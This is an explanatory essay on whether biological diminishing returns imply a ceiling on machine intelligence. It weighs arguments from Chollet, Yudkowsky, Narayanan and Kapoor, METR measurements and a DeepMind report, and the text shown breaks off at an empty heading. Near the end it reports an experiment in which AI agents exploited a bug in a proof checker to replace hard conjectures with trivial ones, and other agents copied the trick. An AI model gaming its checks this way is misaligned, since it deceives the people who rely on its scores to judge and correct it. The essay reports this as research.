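# Do diminishing returns in biology tell us anything about the limits of machine intelligence?

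## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

Diminishing returns occur when each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. They are common in biology. A person who takes up weightlifting gains strength quickly at first, then slowly, and after some years hardly at all. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also speak of training their systems, by which they mean adjusting a program with large amounts of data and compute (the calculation used to build or run it). The shared word raises the question of whether a trained machine will stop getting smarter, as a trained muscle stops growing.

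Whether and where intelligence levels off matters for forecasts of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A limit just above the best human minds would make such a system impossible, but a limit very far above them would offer little reassurance because it would still allow one.

### From resources to effects

People arguing about the limits of intelligence often conflate three separate links. The first is between resources and capability, or how much more capable a system becomes when its developers use more compute, data or engineering effort. The second is between capability and success on a task, such as winning a game or forecasting an election correctly. The third is between success on tasks and effects in the world, such as new medicines or economic growth. Each link has its own returns curve, a graph of output against input, and one curve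 can flatten while the others keep rising.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes several kinds of ceiling in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better ones. Some would hold back capability itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same compute, and training data may lack whatever people know but cannot put into words. Other limits lie in the task, since even a perfect reasoner could lose an unbalanced game or fail to predict a chaotic system. Similarly, no amount of intelligence helps anyone to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. Statisticians call the mistakes that remain for any predictor with the same information irreducible error.

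Other obstacles limit the effects of success at a task. In a car factory, better control software raises throughput and cuts scrap, but the machines' mechanical limits cap the gain. Kording and Marinescu (2025) use this example in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* to argue that the economic returns to intelligence level off when physical equipment does not grow along with it. Their argument would hold even if AI systems became more capable without limit.

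AI could also raise productivity greatly even if extra intelligence brought little benefit. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, grants that individual humans may already be near the point where extra cognitive ability brings little. Smith still expects large productivity gains, because a company can run many copies of an AI at once and give them far more data than a human team could handle.

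### Diminishing returns with and without a ceiling

Diminishing returns do not by themselves imply a limit. The table compares three simple curves, where *x* is the input and each of the other columns gives one curve's output.

| Input *x* | Logarithm (base 10) of *x* | *x*^0.3 | *x*/(*x* + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 0.99 |

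In all three columns the gain per unit of input falls. Raising the input from 1 to 10 takes 9 units and adds 1 to the logarithm, or about 0.11 per unit. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 units and also adds 1, or about 0.001 per unit. The power curve starts at a similar rate and drops to about 0.004 per unit over the last step. Yet neither of these two curves has an upper limit. With a million units of input, the logarithm reaches 6 and the power curve about 63.

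The last column behaves differently. It reaches 0.99999 after a million units of input, but no amount of input brings it to 1. This is saturation, in which output approaches a fixed value, the ceiling, however much input is added. The distance between the best human performance and the ceiling is the headroom. If the best human scores 0.5 on this curve, a machine could nearly double that score, but if the best human scores 0.99, a machine could barely improve on it. So saying that intelligence tops out near the human level means claiming both that the curve has a ceiling and that the best humans are already close to it.

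A ceiling also applies only to a particular task, design and measure. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the airspeed record. By Alexander's account, three or four generations of engine each improved until they neared their limits, and a better technology then took over. The record stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, partly because no government or company had enough reason to pay for the next step. The speed ceiling for propeller aircraft did not apply to aircraft with later kinds of engine.

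A ceiling is hard to detect from early data. In the first three rows of the table, the last column rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in input. A logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, also rises by equal amounts with each tenfold increase, so an observer who stopped at 100 could reasonably conclude that this curve had no ceiling either. The ceiling becomes apparent only in the fourth row, where the gain drops to 0.08.

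The opposite mistake, seeing a plateau too soon, is at least as common. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts that rely on sigmoids, S-shaped curves that steepen until an inflection point and then flatten. Early data contain information about how fast a process grows, but very little about what will eventually slow it. The paper constructs a family of curves with ceilings at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that are identical until the lowest is halfway to its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point could not distinguish them. With noisy data, forecasters tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Predictions of peak oil followed this pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising.

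METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a human professional needs for software tasks that the system completes on half of its attempts. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models and placed the inflection point in June 2025. Their curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either hypothesis. According to Alexander, the next model released did not follow the projected plateau. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, as The Decoder reported, estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is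 strong evidence against a plateau in 2025, though one could still come later.

The width of that interval suggests another source of false plateaus, which is that a test can run out of tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Tests scored in percent have a harder limit, since no model can score above 100. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that scores near the top often fail to separate models in ways that matter for their use. The trend in record scores also does not always have a clear shape. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared how well two kinds of S-curve and a straight line fit the scores on a test of school arithmetic problems, using an index that penalises needless complexity.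 The S-curves scored 44.3 and 45.0 and the line scored 43.5, where lower is better, but these results are too close to show which shape fits best.

### The problem of measuring intelligence on one scale

Unlike length and weight, intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of a returns curve depends on the scale chosen for its vertical axis. Suppose that the last column of the table gives the probability that a system solves a problem. The same results from the same system, expressed as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. These are exactly proportional to the input, with no diminishing returns and no ceiling. The base-10 logarithms of those odds are −1, 0, 1 and 2, so returns diminish again, but still without a ceiling.

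Chess ratings are an example of this problem. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, and some writers have concluded that progress in chess is merely linear. Ord replies that the same record shows exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and sees no clear fact about which description is better.

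Measuring ability in human working time gives a familiar unit but does not remove the problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. A system whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

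Some facts, like which of two systems solves more problems, are the same on every scale that ranks results in the same order. It is therefore safer to discuss ceilings in quantities that people care about directly, such as the share of patients a doctor diagnoses correctly, than in points on an intelligence index.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel raise a more basic objection, that there is no single scale to relabel. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so a system might score 3.56 under one scheme and very differently under another that is equally sensible. They also point out that a list of tasks drawn up by people is likely to leave out things humans cannot do, such as detecting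 electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Other definitions also require a choice of weights. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", requires someone to choose the tasks. The Legg-Hutter measure averages success over all computable environments, so it requires a rule for how much each environment counts. Researchers who build a single index tend to admit the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability number per model, and acknowledges that it does so for simplicity even though no single number really captures a model's abilities.

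If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it is imprecise to speak of "the" ceiling on intelligence, because different tasks have different ceilings. This is as much a problem for people who predict a plateau near the human level as for people who predict a climb to an "IQ of 10,000".

The case for superintelligence does not need the scale, however. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions compare humans and machines one ability at a time. If a machine did better than humans at every task, it would be ahead however the tasks were weighted, so nobody would need to agree on a weighting.

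Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will get that far, because they expect systems built so differently from brains to remain worse than humans at some tasks. Noahpinion disagrees, since machines have tended to overtake humans at the remaining mental tasks almost as fast as anyone can name them. Better measurement theory will not settle this disagreement, which is about what machines will be able to do. A machine could have very large effects without outperforming humans at every task, if it outperformed them at the tasks on which those effects depend.

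### When an analogy counts as evidence

Muscles and AI systems may both show diminishing returns, but a shared pattern does not always make one case evidence about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

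Philosophers have proposed tests that exclude such cases. Mary Hesse required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature that the argument carries over. Paul Bartha requires a clear connection of this kind in the familiar case and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new one, with no critical difference between them. Applying these tests to the comparison with muscle means identifying what makes a muscle stop growing and then asking whether the same kind of cause acts on machines. If the cause is peculiar to living tissue, the comparison doesn't support a forecast about computers, however similar the curves look. If the cause is more general, such as the easiest improvements coming first, it may well apply to machines too.

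Hesse's condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He suggested that pointed metal rods might attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity, without knowing any cause that tied the properties together. So a long list of biological plateaus might be some evidence about machine intelligence even before anyone has explained them. But Franklin's similarities were numerous and specific. Epidemics, the spread of new products and the growth of animal populations all follow S-curves for different reasons, so a shared curve shape alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

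Knowing the cause also helps forecasters predict where a trend will level off. An epidemic slows because it runs out of people to infect, so forecasters can estimate the final number of cases from how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible. For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten defaults to the rule of thumb that it will last about as long again as it already has, which for AI would mean roughly another seven years. The rule gives a rough estimate of when progress might slow, but not of how capable AI would be by then.

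### Three views

One view is that intelligence itself levels off, perhaps not far above the human level. Another is that machines could far exceed human intelligence, because many of the limits on human brains come from biology. A third view is that other inputs, such as data, experiments and physical equipment, limit what even a very intelligent system can achieve.

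## The case that intelligence levels off near the human level

### Intelligence as an efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined skill as how well a system performs a particular task, and intelligence as how efficiently it gains new skills, allowing for what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. By this definition, if two learners start with similar knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

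Chollet complained that AI researchers kept measuring skill, which developers can raise to any level with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet attributes the intelligence to whatever produced the program, whether a team of programmers or a training algorithm.

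Efficiency can have an upper limit even when output does not. Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying the numbers one at a time takes about 500 questions on average. Halving the remaining range with each question takes at most ten, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 possibilities. No method can guarantee an answer in nine, so no large improvement remains. The number of games a player can finish in a day has no such limit, because the player can ask faster or play many games at once without needing fewer questions per game.

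In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted in Noahpinion, Chollet applied this reasoning to superintelligence. He wrote that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an optimum, and compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, more polishing hardly changes it. He added that smart individuals have not quite reached the optimum, which implies that they are close.

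Mathematically, it is hard to dispute that any well-defined learning problem has an optimum. How close people are to it is an empirical question, which the comparison with a ball does not answer. In 2019 Chollet himself saw no *a priori* reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and wrote that a system with greater efficiency or broader scope would be more intelligent than humans. The two positions would be consistent if evidence had since persuaded him that people are near the limit. But such evidence is hard to get, because his definition of intelligence requires adjusting for what each learner knew at the start. He argues that babies are born with assumptions about objects, agents, number and space, and that these make rapid learning possible. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a child's quickness comes from efficient learning and how much from inborn assumptions.

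The optimum also depends on which patterns a learner is able to consider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an earlier essay of Chollet's. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for predicting the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads as

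(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any flips, the formula puts the chance of heads at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it puts it at about two thirds. For a coin with a fixed bias, it predicts about as well within a couple of hundred flips as someone who knew the bias from the start, which leaves little room for a more intelligent predictor to do better.

Now suppose the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated. After 50 repetitions, the formula gives the chance of heads as 51/152, or about one third. Anyone relying on it will guess tails every time and be right on two flips in three, while a person who notices the repetition will be right on nearly all of them. The formula is close to perfect for one class of patterns but can't detect another, and testing it on biased coins wouldn't reveal this failure. People may likewise learn very well from the patterns they can perceive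 and be unaware of others.

Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal for prediction, considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. No real computer can carry it out, so researchers cannot run it to measure how far people fall short. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the inference that because a limit exists, it must be near enough not to matter. He points out that a supernova's heat is also finite, yet a supernova is not harmless.

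### Tools in place of better brains

Chollet grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He does not count these as intelligence, and he thinks people can mostly get them from outside aids. If he is right, a machine's advantages over a single unaided person are weak evidence of its advantages over a well-equipped group.

François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argued against the idea that an AI could improve its own design in an accelerating loop. He repeated its main argument in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argues that intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, and that much of it sits outside the head, in notes, books, computers and other people. Individuals can handle only fairly narrow problems, so the large ones fall to civilisation as a whole. Improving one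 part of such a system makes another part the bottleneck. Chollet's main example is science, which builds better instruments for itself but, in his view, has needed exponentially growing resources to keep progressing at a steady rate.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize tools even more in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. Knowledge and technology made the difference, so on this view biology does not set the limit of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have some important weaknesses, above all slowness, which is why machines beat them so thoroughly at chess, but they argue that few other tasks need long calculations at high speed. When a task does need them,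 as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they claim there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

That standard makes the claim almost impossible to refute. A person who copies every move from a chess engine plays as well as the engine, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. A person with AI would match AI in this sense however capable AI became, so the match is not evidence of a plateau. It may still matter for other questions, such as whether people can keep AI systems under control. Testing whether human thinking is near a ceiling requires comparing AI with people whose tools do not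 do the thinking for them.

On that comparison, memory aids look weaker than Chollet suggests. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post answering the March 2026 argument, Towell agrees that people learn very efficiently from few examples but objects that a notebook stores information without expanding working memory. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can only think about how a few relate at a time, about seven by Towell's estimate. Those 500 variables form 124,750 pairs, and some patterns appear only in groups larger than seven.

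Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape, which is determined by very many parts of the molecule interacting at once. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold largely solved it. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a human tool. But if human tools include programs that find the answer by themselves, his claim that people can match machines becomes as hard to refute as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

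Adding more people has its own drawbacks. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four strong players. The crowd had thousands of times as much brain tissue, but its members could share ideas only through slow written discussion. One game does not establish a general law, and scientific problems are easier to divide among many people than a chess position is. Noahpinion raises a similar doubt about science, however, because researchers have to simplify what they notice before they can explain it to colleagues, while a machine that works directly with large, diffuse patterns does not.

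### Errors that nobody can avoid

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument, which is easier to test. They write that in many areas the irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". Suppose one candidate in an election has a 70 percent chance of winning, given everything that anyone could find out beforehand. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster who had to name the winner would be right 70 percent of the time, and so would anyone else who could tell which candidate was more likely to win. A moderately good forecaster may therefore name the winner as often as a superintelligence would.

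From this they derive two predictions:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They hold this particularly of humans working in teams, and especially of teams with simple automated tools.
- AI will likewise not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction concerns persuading people to act against their own self-interest, so much of the usual evidence on persuasion does not test it. Some experiments only ask people whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI, when they have nothing at stake. In another, participants could be talked into donating a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such results show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They also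 admit that making their predictions precise takes care. Human forecasters are often badly calibrated, so events they call 80 percent likely happen more or less often than that, and human persuaders run out of patience. An AI could gain an advantage by avoiding these minor failings, but it is unclear how large that advantage would have to be to count as meaningful.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members accept that some error is irreducible, but see no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. They doubt that there is a single human level. The best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, because larger populations produce more extreme outliers.

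Forecasting methods have also improved. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting with formal statistics, and he later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's predictions that beat individual forecasters. The AI Futures Project suggests that a writer in 1980 would have wrongly placed the limit of forecasting ability at professional pundits, and a writer in 2010 at individual superforecasters.

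This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the current record is final. It is weaker evidence about how much room for improvement remains, because records can keep rising even as returns diminish. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room for improvement and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. Much of the improvement so far also came from better methods and from combining many people's judgements, which fits the view that tools set the limit of human ability.

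It is also hard to tell how much forecasting error is irreducible. The 70 percent in the election example was the best estimate for someone who knew everything knowable, and real forecasters know much less. A system that could read every local newspaper and every poll might find that the true chance was 90 percent in some elections and 40 percent in others. Its errors would then fall below what had looked like the minimum. Or elections might be so noisy that the extra reading hardly helps. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that elections are partly random, so someone has to measure how much the extra information helps for each kind of event.

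### Human specialities and missing facts

Noah Smith suggests a narrower plateau on Noahpinion, limited to a few mental tasks in which people may be highly specialised. These are finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting the results into language. People may already be close to the theoretical maximum in these tasks. If so, machines could become far better than people at mathematics, in which humans are not specialised, without ever giving much better advice than a thoughtful person.

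Smith gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to have lunch. The conjecture would also explain why AI systems have improved so much at mathematics and coding without seeming much more intelligent than before in ordinary conversation. Smith presents it as a possibility and says nobody knows yet.

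The lunch example may show a shortage of information more than a limit on judgement. Good restaurant advice depends on the asker's tastes, which Tao may not know. Impressions from conversation are also an imprecise measure, because someone who cannot tell good judgement from superb judgement will eventually stop noticing the difference, even if judgement keeps improving. A better test would track the results of advice over time, for example by checking whether people who took a system's recommendations were more satisfied a year later than people who asked a wise friend.

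Smith gives two reasons why such tasks might have a ceiling. First, data hold a limited amount of information, and even infinite computing power could extract no more than that. Second, in a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. More data and more intelligence would both still help, but each extra day of forecast would require measurements twice as precise.

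The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, believes that superintelligence has already arrived and has turned out to be "kind of incremental". He suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, then to one's ten smartest friends, and asking who is smarter. He argues that people know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. Where the world varies smoothly between those facts and answers are easy to check, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, he considers AI's ability close to godlike. But in his view most of what matters depends on complex systems that are less smooth and harder to check. A better reasoner fills the gaps faster but produces no new facts, so the limit is "contact with reality".

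Sosin is right that reasoning alone cannot replace observation, but how many observations a good reasoner needs is still an open question. In the guessing game, every fact comes from the other player's answers, but a good questioner needs ten answers and a poor one needs hundreds. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Chollet's claim that an AI would need experience of its environment. Everyone agrees that a learner needs some experience, but that does not mean it needs a lot, or that gathering it takes "three decades instead of three days".

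The amount of experience needed to learn a task can vary widely, as driving shows. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Teenagers already have years of experience of seeing and moving, so the hours are not strictly comparable. Still, the example shows that we cannot infer the minimum experience a task requires from a slow development programme. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would be much less limited than Sosin's argument suggests, though it would still have to wait for slow events such as drug trials.

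### Reasoning from the best humans and from the body

Chollet's 2017 essay also argued that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with extraordinarily high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. He wrote that this does not happen in practice. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a gifted person who met a great problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

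Yudkowsky answers that the differences between people are too small to show what a different kind of mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If a new ability required ten genetic components, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten. The complete ability would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour its parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to the whole species, and geniuses are slight variations on a shared design. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was not evidence that humans could not reach the Moon.

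His other counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. It surpassed everything that people had learned about Go over the game's history. Yudkowsky argues that no individual could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters. The best human performance was therefore not the limit in Go, and anyone who thinks it is the limit in science or politics should explain what makes those cases different. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error is one such explanation, since Go has no hidden information or chance events, whereas elections have both. AlphaGo Zero's success disproves the general rule that the best human performance is the limit, but it doesn't show which real-world tasks resemble Go.

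The comparison with muscles and metabolism is made more informally. Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor, Smith and Sosin all base their cases on information, tools and the unpredictability of the world, without relying on an analogy with exercise. The argument from the body runs roughly as follows. Strength, endurance and the rate at which a body can burn fuel all level off with training. The brain is an organ that levels off too, since years of study do not turn an average student into Einstein. If such different systems all level off, the cause is probably something general about complicated systems, such as the easiest improvements coming first or each improved part putting more strain on the others. An artificial mind is also a complicated system, so we should expect it to level off too. Some people add that evolution would have made humans smarter if the benefits of greater intelligence had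 outweighed the drawbacks.

Two remarks in Chollet's 2017 essay resemble the part of this argument about strain. He wrote that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and that it was perhaps no coincidence that people with very high IQs suffer more from certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that coordination problems did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. On illness, he argued that any biological system becomes more likely to break down outside the range for which evolution shaped it. The same would be true of unusually clever chimpanzees, which were plainly nowhere near the limit of intelligence.

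Even if the body does level off for general reasons, those reasons do not determine the level at which it stops improving. The AI Futures Project compares placing the limit of intelligence at the best human mind to seeing that the fastest human runs at about 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Human running speed does have a limit, but that limit is specific to legs. Yudkowsky makes the related point that evolution never produced animals with steel bones or with wheels for limbs because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Engineers do not have to work through such a series, and they use both steel and wheels.

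## The case that machines can go far beyond humans

People who expect machines to far exceed humans argue that nothing makes the human level of intelligence special. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends its signals through living cells, and most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. A computer has none of these limits, so they see no reason for machines to stop improving at the human level.

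### Thinking faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue from speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The transistors in a computer chip switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Taking one billion for the transistor, the ratio is

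10^9 / 10^2 = 10^7,

or ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. That leaves

10^7 / 10^3 = 10^4,

so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

The allowance of 1,000 switches covers a spike whose strength changes at 999 points along its route. Only switches that must happen in sequence count, because parallel ones need more hardware but take no extra time. The allowance doesn't cover deciding whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 more sequential steps. If it needed 1,000 more, the machine would be 5,000 times faster than a person instead of 10,000.

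This is good evidence that the slowness of neurons does not limit thought in general, but it doesn't show how much hardware a fast mind would need. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, and a computer with too few circuits would have to simulate them in turns and lose much of its speed. Computers also have to move data around, and according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A machine's thinking speed therefore depends on its memory layout as well as its transistors.

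Faster thinking also doesn't guarantee better ideas. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster. More time to think between observations should lead to better decisions, but Hutter, like Noah Smith, suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. To a machine thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years. Speed helps most when a system can try many possibilities and check each one without waiting for results from the outside world.

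### Copying and sharing

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), considers a wider set of advantages. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. This avoids the problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, in which people who use AI can never fall behind it.

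The report lists six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve:

- They take in and produce information quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- Extra compute lets them think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to better hardware, possibly even while running.
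- Developers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and can pause and restart the copies at will.
- Copies can exchange full records of their experience. If they are identical, they can also pool the adjustments that each makes to itself as it learns.

Copying has no close human equivalent. A hospital that wants a second expert surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, whereas a company with one expert AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow. That number could rise quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the available compute by about 1.5 each year, growing investment by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together these give

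1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. This is growth in effective compute, which counts a method twice as efficient as twice the compute. Ten years at this rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of a present-day system than there are people. All three figures are uncertain, however, and nobody knows whether the trends will last that long. More capable systems may also need much more compute per copy.

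Genewein and colleagues conclude from these advantages that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts the intelligence of AI collectives. This could hold even if individual systems never get far past the human level, because millions of them could divide a problem among themselves, as companies and research fields do. They would also communicate much faster than the crowd that lost to Kasparov.

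How much a group can outperform its members is less clear. Human groups benefit from their members' different skills. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much copies of a single system could benefit in the same way, since they might all make the same mistakes. Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part. The case for collectives is therefore strongest for work that divides easily, such as searching a large program for errors, and weaker for problems that require one person to see how everything fits together.

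### What could stop machines near the human level

The DeepMind report also discusses seven obstacles to progress beyond AGI. Developers may run short of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Research may become harder as the easy discoveries run out. Current kinds of neural networks may turn out to be the wrong approach, and governments or companies may decide to slow down. The other two obstacles, the "abstraction barrier" and the "evaluation problem", are more specific reasons why machine intelligence might stop improving near the human level.

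The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Today's systems learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can recombine these concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones, because that takes an experiencing agent who connects symbols to physical reality. If he is right, a single AI system might surpass people in speed and memory but not in the ideas it can form.

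To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. But nobody alive before Newton could have done that either. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, and they made many new observations along the way. A fairer test would give the model instruments and a comparable amount of working time, and check whether it invented any of the missing concepts.

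Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements to date, including new theorems and AlphaFold's protein structures, mostly work within concepts that people had already developed. Most human research does the same, so AI's lack of revolutionary concepts is weak evidence that it cannot form them. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that collectives of AI systems could go far beyond AGI even if no member could form such concepts. That is plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve, but if a problem requires a new concept, it is hard to see how adding more systems would help.

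Developers train a system by scoring its output, so the evaluation problem is to find a score that still tracks improvement after the system has overtaken its human judges. Systems that train hard against an automatic score also tend to find its faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

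Ord sees a similar risk in current training methods. Much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a program can check. On other tasks, performance may level off even with unlimited compute. That would produce the pattern Smith noticed, with great progress in mathematics and little in giving advice. But on Ord's account, the plateau would come from the training method rather than a limit on judgement, so a better way of scoring advice could remove it.

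### A mathematical upper bound

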